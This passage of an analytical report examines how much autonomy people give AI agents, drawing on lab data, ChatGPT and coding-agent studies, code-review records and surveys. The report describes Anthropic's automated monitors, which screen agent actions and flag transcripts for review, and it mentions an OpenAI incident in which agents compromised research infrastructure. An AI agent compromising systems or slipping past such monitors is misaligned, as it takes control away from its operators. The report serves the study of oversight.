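| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without a human |

Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where people still direct Claude closely.

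The 26% is compatible with the 2025 survey, in which most staff could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. A human still supervises work at AL4, whereas some survey respondents probably took "fully delegate" to mean that nobody checked the work. An engineer who assigns a whole experiment to Claude and then reviews the results would count towards the 26% but might not say she had fully delegated anything.

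The rise may also look more sudden than the underlying change, because the index counts work that crosses a threshold. If much of the work in February was already close to AL4, a small increase in independence could have moved a quarter of it past that threshold. Average levels for each month would help show whether this happened.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method across companies. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directed the work, which Slack messages may not show accurately. A researcher might tell colleagues that Claude ran the analysis but leave out the six corrections she typed along the way, so the ratings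 would overstate Claude's independence. If such messages were more common in August than in February, the index would also overstate the increase.

There is less evidence that Claude can take over decisions about what to research. In the June essay, Anthropic compared the next steps that researchers chose with those that its models proposed, and the best model's proposal was better 64% of the time. But Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic picked the 129 moments in the comparison because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. The result shows that Claude can sometimes correct a poor decision, not that it chooses better in general.

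Automated systems as well as employees check these agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

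Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged. This implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which human safety reviewers see roughly one in every one to two million. The company's central oversight is therefore almost entirely automated, and human supervision depends on the employees who assigned the work.

### OpenAI's researchers still intervene

OpenAI has published similar figures, which help show whether the pattern is specific to one company. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the agents as parallel workers around researchers who still decide what needs doing, and warns against treating the 3.1 figure as the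 number of researchers that agents could replace.

The difference between OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 to one and the 19 to one in Anthropic's research teams is not good evidence that Anthropic's researchers delegate six times as much, because the companies may count subagents, waiting time and research staff differently. OpenAI counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as researchers, and its usage figures exclude some of its tools.

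OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

The same figure implies that a substantial minority of these successes, perhaps close to half, needed no intervention. That is a good deal of autonomy for a job that would take a person much of a working day. But OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Human judgement may matter most on those tasks, because neither a test nor a clear result shows whether the agent did well.

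OpenAI's researchers also seem to still do most of the planning themselves. Every category of agent use grew between January and August, including technical help and the monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text agents produced. That share understates how much planning agents do, because a plan is short compared with the code that carries it out.

The August figures reflect company policy and a recent security incident as well as how much researchers were willing to delegate. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions.

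### Do AI companies preview the wider economy?

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its engineers' experience might be "an instructive harbinger of broader societal transformation", but warned that the findings probably didn't generalise to other organisations yet. AI companies may offer a preview of how others will use agents because their staff get new models early and have time to find out what works. Other firms may adopt similar habits if they later get equally capable tools at an affordable price.

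Ordinary users have not clearly followed Anthropic's staff in giving agents more autonomy. The longest run of actions in the average internal session at Anthropic more than doubled during 2025, but the median turn among Claude Code users in general still lasted less than a minute in January 2026. The two measures aren't equivalent, but if the staff's habits are an early sign of how others will use agents, they have so far predicted the habits of the heaviest users better than those of typical ones.

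Cost is one reason to expect a long delay. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 each. Over 250 working days, that is at least $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively. An AI company can supply its own staff without paying retail prices, and faster research may be worth that much to it. A hotel chain or a law firm would need a very large return to justify running dozens of agents for each employee.

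AI companies also hire people who suit this way of working. NDTV reports that Anthropic's hiring managers mentioned candidates' record with AI tools in about 5% of assessments for technical roles in 2024, and that the rate had tripled by 2026. Over a similar period, junior staff fell from 21% to 14% of employees in technical departments. A team with more senior people who are experienced with agents may delegate more even if no individual delegates more than before. Its members also write software, which they can often test automatically, and they can ask the people who built the model why it failed, whereas a nurse or a primary school teacher can do neither.

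The companies' incentives affect what they publish. Axios points out that Anthropic benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary, and Anthropic released the October study while preparing to sell shares to the public. The figures for agent hours and AI-led research therefore call for caution. Results such as the 80% waiting time seem less self-serving, but a company that wants permission to build more powerful systems also benefits from showing that people remain in control.

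Outsiders have had few ways to check how AI companies use their own agents. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in January 2026 that evidence on automated AI research came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. METR has since had deeper access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This makes it more plausible that agents are doing substantial work there, but METR studied the speed of progress, not how closely staff supervise the agents. Anthropic also redacted much of the report, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

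Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote the October study, had found in July that AI was having no significant effect on the American labour market, according to Fortune (2026). This is some evidence that Anthropic's hiring pattern has not spread rapidly, but it is weak evidence about delegation, since a firm can hand a lot of work to agents without changing how many people it employs. Interviews at customer firms are better evidence about delegation.

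The labs' experience is most likely to apply to other firms where it doesn't depend on unusual staff or cheap computing. For example, any firm whose agents produce more than its employees can read will have to decide what to check. The labs' ratios of agent hours to human hours are much less likely to apply elsewhere, because they depend on how many agents an employer can afford to run and how much of its work can safely go unread.

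## Usage records from other providers and independent researchers

Most of the figures so far come from Anthropic and cover its own models, so the pattern could be specific to its customers or its way of counting. Other researchers' records of ChatGPT use and software development only partly match it. In ChatGPT, requests to carry out a task have stayed level or become a smaller share of use. In software development, agents write more of the code, and at one company that doubled its output, people review a smaller share of the code.

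### What people ask ChatGPT for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified about 1.1 million messages, each from a different conversation, sent between May 2024 and June 2025. The sample covers only consumer plans, not business or education accounts, and excludes users who gave an age under 18 or had opted out of having their messages used for training.

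A model gave each message one of three labels. *Asking* means seeking information or advice, such as what to look for in a health plan. *Doing* means requesting output that the assistant will mostly create, such as an email or code. *Expressing* covers messages that do neither.

| Messages | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, July 2024 | About 46% | About 46% | Just under 8% |
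| All, late June 2025 | 51.6% | 34.6% | 13.8% |
| Work-related only, whole period | 35% | 56% | 9% |

The share of "Doing" fell by about 11 percentage points in a year. Over the first half of 2025, this trend is the opposite of the one in the Claude.ai series, where the automation share rose between January and August.

The number of "doing" messages rose even as their share fell. ChatGPT's daily volume grew from 451 million messages in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. Applying the shares in the table gives roughly 210 million "doing" messages a day at the start and 910 million at the end. Messages per user also rose in every sign-up cohort, so a typical user may have given ChatGPT more tasks than before while asking it even more questions.

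Part of the fall comes from a shift away from using ChatGPT for work. Work-related messages dropped from 47% to 27% of the total, and the published averages imply that about 32% of non-work messages are "doing", compared with 56% of work messages. If both rates had stayed fixed, the shift would have lowered the overall "doing" share by about five points, a little under half of the fall.

The departure of programmers explains much less of the shift from doing to asking. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of messages, which Chatterji and colleagues think may be because programmers moved to the API and to coding agents such as Codex. But work-related technical help is split evenly between asking and doing, so losing it would hardly change the balance. The decline of writing, from 36% to 24% of messages, probably mattered more, because writing requests are more likely than others to be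 doing.

Six of the seven authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and outsiders cannot relabel the private messages. However, the team published most of its classification prompts and tested them against human judgements on a public collection of chats. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that ChatGPT is useful, but it is less clear that it would gain from a low share of "doing" messages.

### Why "doing" is not automation

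OpenAI labels single messages, using up to ten earlier messages as context, while Anthropic labels whole conversations. If someone revises a best man's speech over ten rounds, OpenAI might count ten "doing" messages, while Anthropic would probably count one conversation as augmentation.

Many "doing" requests also leave the model little to decide. About two-thirds of writing messages ask ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise change text that the user supplied. An "asking" message can give the model more influence over a decision. For example, a runner with a sore knee who asks whether to enter a race, and does whatever ChatGPT advises, has let ChatGPT decide for her. If she asks for a recovery plan she can print, the label changes to "doing", even though ChatGPT may weigh the same facts about her knee.

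In their work on Copilot, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft label what the user is trying to accomplish separately from what the AI does in the conversation. When someone asks how to fix a dripping tap, the user's goal is the repair, and the AI's part is to explain how to do it. Counting the whole repair as the AI's work would exaggerate what it did. Labeling the two separately helps identify who performs a task, but it doesn't establish whether the user checked the explanation before starting the repair.

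The gap between a request's topic and the autonomy it gives matters more once an assistant can act. Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the agent in Perplexity's web browser, which can click through sites on a user's behalf, and described who adopted it and what they used it for. An agent asked to book a table has less autonomy if it stops before confirming the booking than if it confirms the booking itself, though the topic is the same in both cases.

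### The same ChatGPT users over time

None of Anthropic's chat data follows individual users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a separate study also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, followed individuals by paying 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete histories. The exports contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Neither researcher works for OpenAI, although they used its model and adapted its three labels. They labelled each user message and gave each conversation its most common label.

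The share of "doing" conversations stayed roughly level in three of the countries and rose only in Nigeria. The researchers also compared 449 people's first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of "expressing" conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points, while "asking" fell by 10.6 and "doing" by 3.0. New users can't have caused these changes, since the comparison covers the same people in both periods.

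The fall in doing is weaker evidence than it looks, because shares must add up to 100% and the growth of expressing had to reduce something else. Doing accounted for only about a fifth of the combined loss in asking and doing. It probably became slightly more common relative to asking, since the ChatGPT-wide figures make it unlikely that doing began as less than about a fifth of all asking and doing conversations.

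The expressing category may also include some delegated tasks. One of the researchers read 100 expressive conversations from each country and found that in nearly all of them the user asked for information, for advice or for a task to be done. For example, a conversation in which a student asks for an essay outline could be labeled expressing if most of her messages describe her panic about the deadline.

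The participants came from Clickworker, a site for paid online microtasks, and many were students. They aren't representative of their countries or of ChatGPT's users worldwide. Still, if years of practice reliably led people to delegate more in their chats, a group this experienced should have shown some sign of it, but none appeared, at least in the kinds of requests they made.

### Claude Code as outsiders record it

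Two outside datasets can be used to check Anthropic's figures on how long its coding agent runs. Jellyfish Research, part of a company whose software tracks the output of engineering teams, analysed Claude Code telemetry from client firms up to late April 2026, but doesn't say how many firms or turns it covered.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains nearly 18,000 sessions collected from January to September 2026 from 589 developers who had installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents and stores the logs with their public code. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. Unlike the company records, the dataset comes from researchers at Stanford University, and anyone can reanalyse the transcripts.

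| Claude Code data | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, around January 2026 | 40–55 seconds | Over 45 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research, to April 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues, January–September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

In all three, typical turns are short and a very small number are long. The users and definitions differ, so the rows shouldn't be read as a series in which the longest runs doubled by April and then shrank. Jellyfish Research measures elapsed time, including gaps in which the agent is idle. It also counts in whole minutes with a minimum of one, so its median can't fall below a minute.

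Some of its longest runs involved very little work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another checked something every ten minutes and produced no output. These agents ran without human direction but made few decisions.

Jellyfish Research's chart gives limited support to its conclusion that newer models are extending the longest runs. The 99.9th percentile of run length rose above 150 minutes when people began using Claude Opus 4.7, but by late April it had settled near 90, within the range of roughly 70 to 100 minutes where the older Opus 4.6 had held steady. Early users may have caused the initial rise by trying the new model on unusually big jobs.

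In the same analysis, 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of ordinary turns. Supervision counted as low if the person was active for no more than 30% of the turn. This definition makes the result almost automatic, because the activity needed to exceed 30% grows with the length of the turn. One minute of typing is 50% of a two-minute turn, but a developer would have to be active for more than 28 minutes of a 94-minute turn to exceed 30%. A developer who checked on the agent every 15 minutes and redirected it twice would still be counted as providing low supervision.

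### Agents write more code, and users object as often

Baumann and colleagues also measured who wrote the code that developers kept. They compared the agent's edits with each *commit*, a set of changes that a developer saves to the project's history. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which they call *vibe coding*. In 25%, the person wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining code. In the remaining 34%, the person and the agent both wrote part of the committed code.

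Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. This is the clearest upward trend in any of the outside records, but the mix of projects changed at the same time. Between the April and September data releases, the number of code repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. About 16% of all sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The researchers report that the trend is statistically significant in a mixed-effects regression, which can account for lasting differences between users or projects, but they don't report how much individual developers changed.

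Supervision within the sessions stayed about the same between January and September. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Pushback was equally common when the agent wrote nearly all the code.

The pushback figure depends on a model's labels, which matched human judgements 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback. A level rate could also hide a change in either direction. If agents were making fewer mistakes by September, users who objected just as often had become more demanding. But if agents now did more work per prompt, the same rate would mean fewer objections per line of code.

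Users were especially likely to interrupt the agent before any code existed. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan and ask to leave planning mode, an action that made up only 0.1% of its tool calls overall. This data, which Anthropic didn't collect, fits Anthropic's finding that people reject plans far more often than permission requests.

Developers who object often may still not check code carefully. Using an automated scanner, the researchers found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines in vibe-coded commits and 0.12 in commits written entirely by people. Differences between the projects may affect these rates, and scanners sometimes flag code that has no real flaw. Still, developers accepted the vibe-coded commits into public projects after whatever review they gave them.

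The dataset also omits sessions that developers abandoned without committing anything, because those logs never become public. It therefore excludes cases in which someone gave the agent a lot of autonomy, disliked the result and discarded it, along with any lessons those developers drew about supervising the agent next time.

In a study of AI agents and software productivity, Sarkar (2025) found that more experienced developers accepted agents' code more readily. Claude Code's experienced users similarly have a higher auto-approval rate, but the reason is uncertain in both cases. Senior engineers may trust the agent more, or they may get better code because they write better instructions.

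### Human review at a company that doubled its output

Session logs end when the agent stops, but in most companies a developer then submits the changes as a pull request, and a colleague reviews them before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this process at one medium-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

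In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They first reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, up from almost none when the data began.

Human review didn't keep pace:

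| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

These shares understate the growth in pull requests without human review, because the total number of pull requests also grew, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. For every 100 pull requests a company produced in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. It later produced 310, of which about 99 had none, or about nine times as many.

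Yet people also reviewed more pull requests than before. On the same scale, the number with some human review rose from 89 to about 211, and the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. The number of reviewers grew by half, so each handled twice as many pull requests but commented on about as many as before, and most of the extra approvals had no written comment.

The comparison between individual pull requests suggests that the staff had not come to trust AI's code. When He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, people were just as likely to review the AI-labelled ones. Since the mandate, those had also drawn about 9% more human comments and taken about 20% longer from first review to completion. By the end, though, so few pull requests lacked the label that the unlabelled ones may have been unusual.

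Two other causes fit better. Reviewers had more code than they could read, and late in the period the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The second was a management decision, so developers whose work now skips human review may not have chosen that and may not like it.

The study also can't detect the first check, in which the developer who started the agent reads what it wrote. If developers were reading more of their own agents' work, the loss of a colleague's review would matter less. That seems demanding, though, because agents were processing far more text for each pull request. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold per developer, while pull requests rose by a factor of about 1.7.

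Rough measures of quality did not worsen. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work declined slightly, and pull request authors were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis, and none of its employees is an author. It is an unusually favourable case because it doesn't limit AI spending and has many new projects. Other firms may reach the same bottleneck later, and those that keep human review compulsory may never let it change their review rate.

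### Review in public projects

Public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, can help check whether that company is typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) includes an analysis of 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. This is a minimum, because many people use AI without leaving a trace.

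Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for those with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. The true difference could be larger, because the group without signs of AI includes undetected AI work.

But the difference in review rates disappears when each contributor counts equally. For example, if one person submits 200 AI-written changes that nobody reviews, and 20 colleagues each submit five that somebody reviews, only a third of the changes are reviewed even though 20 of the 21 people follow the usual rules. The lower rate for AI work in these projects comes from a minority of prolific contributors rather than from a general relaxation of review.

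Among the heaviest users, whom the study calls "fleet operators", presumably because they run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the tools existed, so much of the gap between them and other contributors was already there. The gap has since widened by about 20 points.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that a person made with AI closed without an explicit review by anyone else. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. In human-only work, by contrast, contributors with little ownership waited longer.

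A missing review record doesn't prove that nobody checked the change, because a maintainer can read it, find it sound and merge it without filling in the review form. Small changes also need less discussion, and newcomers may use AI mainly for those. The result describes how such projects handle AI work, but the records can't show whether the same maintainers used to be stricter.

### How each source bears on a rise in autonomy

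The last column below asks whether the source gives evidence that people came to direct or check AI systems less over time.

| Source | What it counts | Main result | Rise in autonomy granted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages, 2024–2025 | Doing fell from about 46% to 35% | Weak evidence against; requests for output are a poor measure |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Donated ChatGPT conversations, 2022–2026 | Doing fell 3 points among the same users | Weak evidence against, for the same reason |
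| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code turns, to April 2026 | Longest 0.1% of turns last over 94 minutes | Cannot address: no lasting trend |
| Baumann and colleagues | Coding-agent sessions, 2026 | Vibe coding rose from under 20% to over 50%; interruptions and pushback stayed level | Supports it for writing code, but not for supervision during sessions |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests at one company, 2024–2026 | Human review fell from 89% to 68% | Supports it, though workload and company policy explain much of the fall |
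| *Comprehension Audits* | Pull requests at 224 AI organisations, from 2024 | Review of AI work is lower only because of prolific contributors | Supports it for the heaviest users only |
| *On Autopilot?* | Open-source pull requests | Most work made with AI had no explicit review | Cannot address: no comparison over time |

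## What firms, workers and developers say in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews can capture the rules and reasons behind how much autonomy people give AI agents, which logs and pull requests leave out. But most large surveys cover only whether and how widely people use agents, and they show use growing quickly among big companies and developers. There is less evidence on what agents may do without approval, and it comes mainly from a 2025 study of people who build agents and from interviews at 58 firms. It describes a good deal of human checking.

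### Use, extent and permission

Suppose the hotel chain now has an agent that handles bookings. A survey firm could ask the manager whether her company uses agents (yes), how widely it uses them (at all thirty hotels), and what the agent may do without a person's approval (move a booking, but not refund a guest). If she then let the agent give refunds, only her third answer would change.

Most published questions are of the first two kinds. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year and publishes its question on AI use with the answers (Stack Overflow, 2025). Our World in Data documents how that question changed in 2026, and TraeAI reproduces another from a shorter Stack Overflow survey in April 2026. The consultancy McKinsey asks about extent in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). *Measuring Agents in Production*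 (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) came closest to asking about permission, with a question to builders about how long their agents run before a person steps in.

| Survey | Question or topic | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" | Use |
| Stack Overflow, 2026, from Our World in Data | "Do you currently use AI tools or AI agents in your role at work?" | Use, more broadly defined |
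| Stack Overflow, April 2026, from TraeAI | "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" | Use of agents |
| McKinsey, 2026, from Tinkoff and colleagues | Whether the organisation is scaling AI agents | Extent |
| Anthropic's survey of Claude users, 2026 | What share of your work tasks AI could do entirely on its own | Perceived capability |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | How many steps the agent runs before human intervention | Limits on one kind of autonomy |

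Small changes in wording can alter survey results. A developer who writes all her own code but drafts emails with a chatbot could truthfully answer no to Stack Overflow's 2025 question and yes to the 2026 one. The 2026 version also asks people to tick kinds of AI tools from a list, which may remind them of tools they would otherwise forget. The share answering yes could therefore rise between the two years even if nobody's habits had changed.

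Headline figures can also include people who don't yet use AI tools. Stack Overflow's widely quoted 84% for 2025 combines the 78.5% who used them with the 5.3% who only planned to. About three in ten of the survey's respondents didn't answer the question.

### Large firms are using agents more widely

Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in 2026, up from 27% in 2025. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

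The 2026 survey ran from 4 May to 8 June and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. About 620 came from the larger organisations. In a random sample of that size, chance would typically move a figure of 40% by no more than four points either way, so the 13-point rise seems unlikely to be due to chance. But the answers come from whoever completed an online survey, and a different mix of respondents could explain part of the change. McKinsey's 2025 survey included staff at all levels, some of whom may not have known whether their employer's agents were still being trialled.

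Even organisations that are scaling agents may use them in only a few departments. In IDM, 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The combined figures for large and small organisations suggest that about 28% were scaling agents somewhere, so more than half of those weren't doing so in IT, the most common place.

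Comparisons across years also need the same group of firms. In McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*, which presents the 2025 results by industry, 24% of respondents in technology reported using agents in software engineering. The 10% for 2026 covers every industry and counts only agents that firms were scaling, so the gap between the two figures is not evidence of a fall in use.

None of these figures measures how much freedom the agents have. If the hotel chain extends its booking agent from one hotel to thirty but starts requiring approval for every refund, it has scaled the agent while reducing its autonomy. Slow scaling may also reflect cost rather than distrust. Tinkoff and colleagues report that organisations are also starting to deal with what AI costs.

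The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses has the same limitation, because the bureau asks whether a business uses AI but not what the AI may do unsupervised. The bureau also changed its question in November 2025, so a rise in reported use from before that date to after it could come from the new wording.

### Builders keep most agents on short runs

Pan and colleagues collected 306 survey responses between July and October 2025 and kept the 86 that described agents in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams, whose agents did jobs such as preparing requests for insurance approval, helping sales staff and investigating software failures.

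Of the deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Because every question was optional, these figures describe only 60 systems. If those systems were a random sample, a result of 68% would be compatible with a true share of about 56% to 79%.

The number of steps is an incomplete measure of autonomy. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance, so an agent could complete many steps while making few choices. The insurance agent, for example, looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. An agent that also takes three steps but pays a supplier on the third has more power to cause harm than the insurance agent does. Developers also told the researchers that they limited steps partly to keep response times down, so a short run doesn't always reflect a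 wish for oversight.

The interviews show more clearly what agents are allowed to do. One team's agent recommends fixes for live systems, and engineers decide whether to carry them out. Another team's agent can read production data and write a bug report but can't change anything. Agents that deal with outside customers tend to have the strictest limits, including required human approval at critical steps. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with automatic checks before any change reached the real system.

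Pan and colleagues also asked how deployed agents are evaluated. Only 31 people answered, and about 23 of them (74%) used human evaluation. Pan and colleagues write that 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", which overstates the result because respondents could choose several methods and didn't necessarily rely on human evaluation most. About half (52%) used a language model as a judge, and three-quarters of those combined it with human checks.

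Evaluation also differs from approval, because it includes experts writing test questions for an agent under development, which might later run with nobody watching. In some of the interviewed firms, however, people check the output in daily use. Two teams have a model score its confidence in each answer, then send experts the low-confidence answers and a random selection of the rest.

The builders kept people involved mainly because they often had no quick way to tell whether an agent was right. Programmers can run tests on code, but a mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may go unnoticed until a claim loses money or a patient's treatment is delayed. If reliable automatic checks become available for such work, firms may let agents run longer without tolerating more errors. Pan and colleagues think firms may keep people involved even then, as a deliberate design choice.

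Research prototypes ran for more steps than deployed agents. The researchers take this as a sign that developers experiment with autonomy and then reduce it before release. But the comparison covers different systems at a single point in time, so it could also mean that agents designed for long runs are seldom released.

Many respondents came through the researchers' networks and events at the University of California, Berkeley. The deployed systems don't include agents that companies had abandoned, perhaps because those agents had too much freedom. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey was a single round that closed in October 2025, so it can't show whether the limits have since loosened.

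### Developers use agents more and trust AI less

Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that developers' use of AI tools rose in 2025 while their trust in them fell. According to Tech Brew (2025), the share of developers using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84% in a year. Over the same period, the share with favourable views of the tools fell from 70% to 60%, and the share who distrusted their accuracy rose from 31% to 46%.

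These trends are compatible. As AI tools spread, they reach developers who were sceptical from the start and adopt them under pressure from an employer or a deadline. Regular use also exposes people to more mistakes. Distrust gives developers a reason to check an agent's work, but the survey answers don't show whether they do. A tired developer may still accept code from an agent she thinks is often wrong.

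Agents were far less common than AI tools in general. About 31% of developers used them at least monthly in 2025, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 14% used them daily and 38% had no plans to adopt them. Among developers who used agents, 70% said they saved time on some tasks. But 87% of developers worried about the accuracy of agents' output, and 81% about security and privacy.

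Daily use of agents had probably grown a great deal by April 2026. Stack Overflow's account of its survey that month, reposted by TraeAI, puts daily use at 40% among developers, 52% among software architects and 50% among senior executives. These figures seem to refer to agents, because they accompany a chart comparing agent use in 2025 and 2026, but the text also uses the looser term "embedded tools". If they do refer to agents, daily agent use among developers nearly tripled in about a year.

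Some of that growth may reflect pressure from employers. Students (38%) and academic researchers (28%) reported less daily use, and Stack Overflow suggests this may be partly because they don't have workplace productivity goals. Developers who use agents every day because their managers expect it have not necessarily become more comfortable letting the agents work unsupervised.

The sample may also be shifting. Our World in Data warns that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. Developers who ask a chatbot instead have less reason to visit the site, so the survey may increasingly miss the people who rely on AI most. It would then understate the growth in AI use and overstate the loss of trust.

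### Claude users who delegate more are more optimistic

Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, whose opinions can be compared with how they use AI. It estimated each person's automation share from five to 20 sessions.

The estimates of each person's automation share are noisy because they rest on so few sessions. If half of a person's sessions are automated, the share in a random sample of 20 will typically differ from the true share by about 11 percentage points, and in a sample of five by about 22. Anthropic's results imply that automation shares across respondents have a standard deviation of about 22 points, so a substantial part of the apparent difference between people is chance. Such noise tends to weaken correlations, so the true links between delegation and opinion may be stronger than the measured ones.

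Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share it would be able to do in 12 months. Nearly six in ten respondents chose a higher band for next year than for today. The Decoder's headline, *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, exaggerated the answers for today. The article reports that 33% of respondents chose the band from 30% to 60% of tasks, 14% chose the band from 60% to 90%, and about 4% chose a higher one. Those groups add up to about half of respondents, but many people in the first may have had a third of their tasks in mind. Only about 18% chose a band wholly above half.

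People with higher automation shares said that AI could do more of their work, both now and in a year. Anthropic suggests that delegating may raise people's opinion of AI, or that people who already think well of AI may delegate more. An accountant who hands over whole reconciliations, for example, learns which ones AI gets right, and that may improve her opinion of it. The survey opened in April and the usage records begin in May, so the dates don't show which came first. The type of job could also explain both, because someone whose work consists of short, well-defined tasks has more to delegate and more reason to think AI could do it.

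Heavier delegators were also more optimistic about how AI would affect their jobs over the next year. Optimism rose with automation share on all six topics Anthropic asked about: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. The link was strongest for pay and finding a new job. "Autonomy" here means the worker's own freedom at work, so this result doesn't show that people want AI to have more autonomy.

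Enthusiasm for AI could produce both the delegation and the optimism. Anthropic can't rule this out, but it reports that the results barely change after controlling for how long people have used Claude.ai, which it treats as a rough measure of enthusiasm. This is a weak test, because sign-up date is a poor indicator of how someone feels now, and in Anthropic's own chat data from February, longer-standing users delegated less than newer ones.

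The people missing from the sample could matter even more. As in the tenure comparison, the sample leaves out people who gave up on Claude after poor results, and it also leaves out many who lost their jobs and the work accounts that came with them. The heavy delegators who remain are disproportionately people who have had good results from delegating.

A common worry is that people who hand over whole tasks stop learning and would therefore get worse at checking the results. In the survey, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as anyone else. But these are self-assessments, and Anthropic acknowledges that skills can fade in someone who feels they are learning. A test in which light and heavy delegators looked for planted mistakes would be more informative.

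Women delegated less than men, but the 7.3-point gap in automation share is about a third of the standard deviation across users, so the two groups overlap heavily. Women also spent more active time in chat and tended to work with Claude more iteratively. These comparisons are based on roughly 1,200 women, and women who use Claude regularly may differ from those who don't. Anthropic controlled for occupational group but not for each person's daily work. Someone who writes software and someone who coordinates the people writing it would have different amounts of work to delegate, even if they were in the same group.

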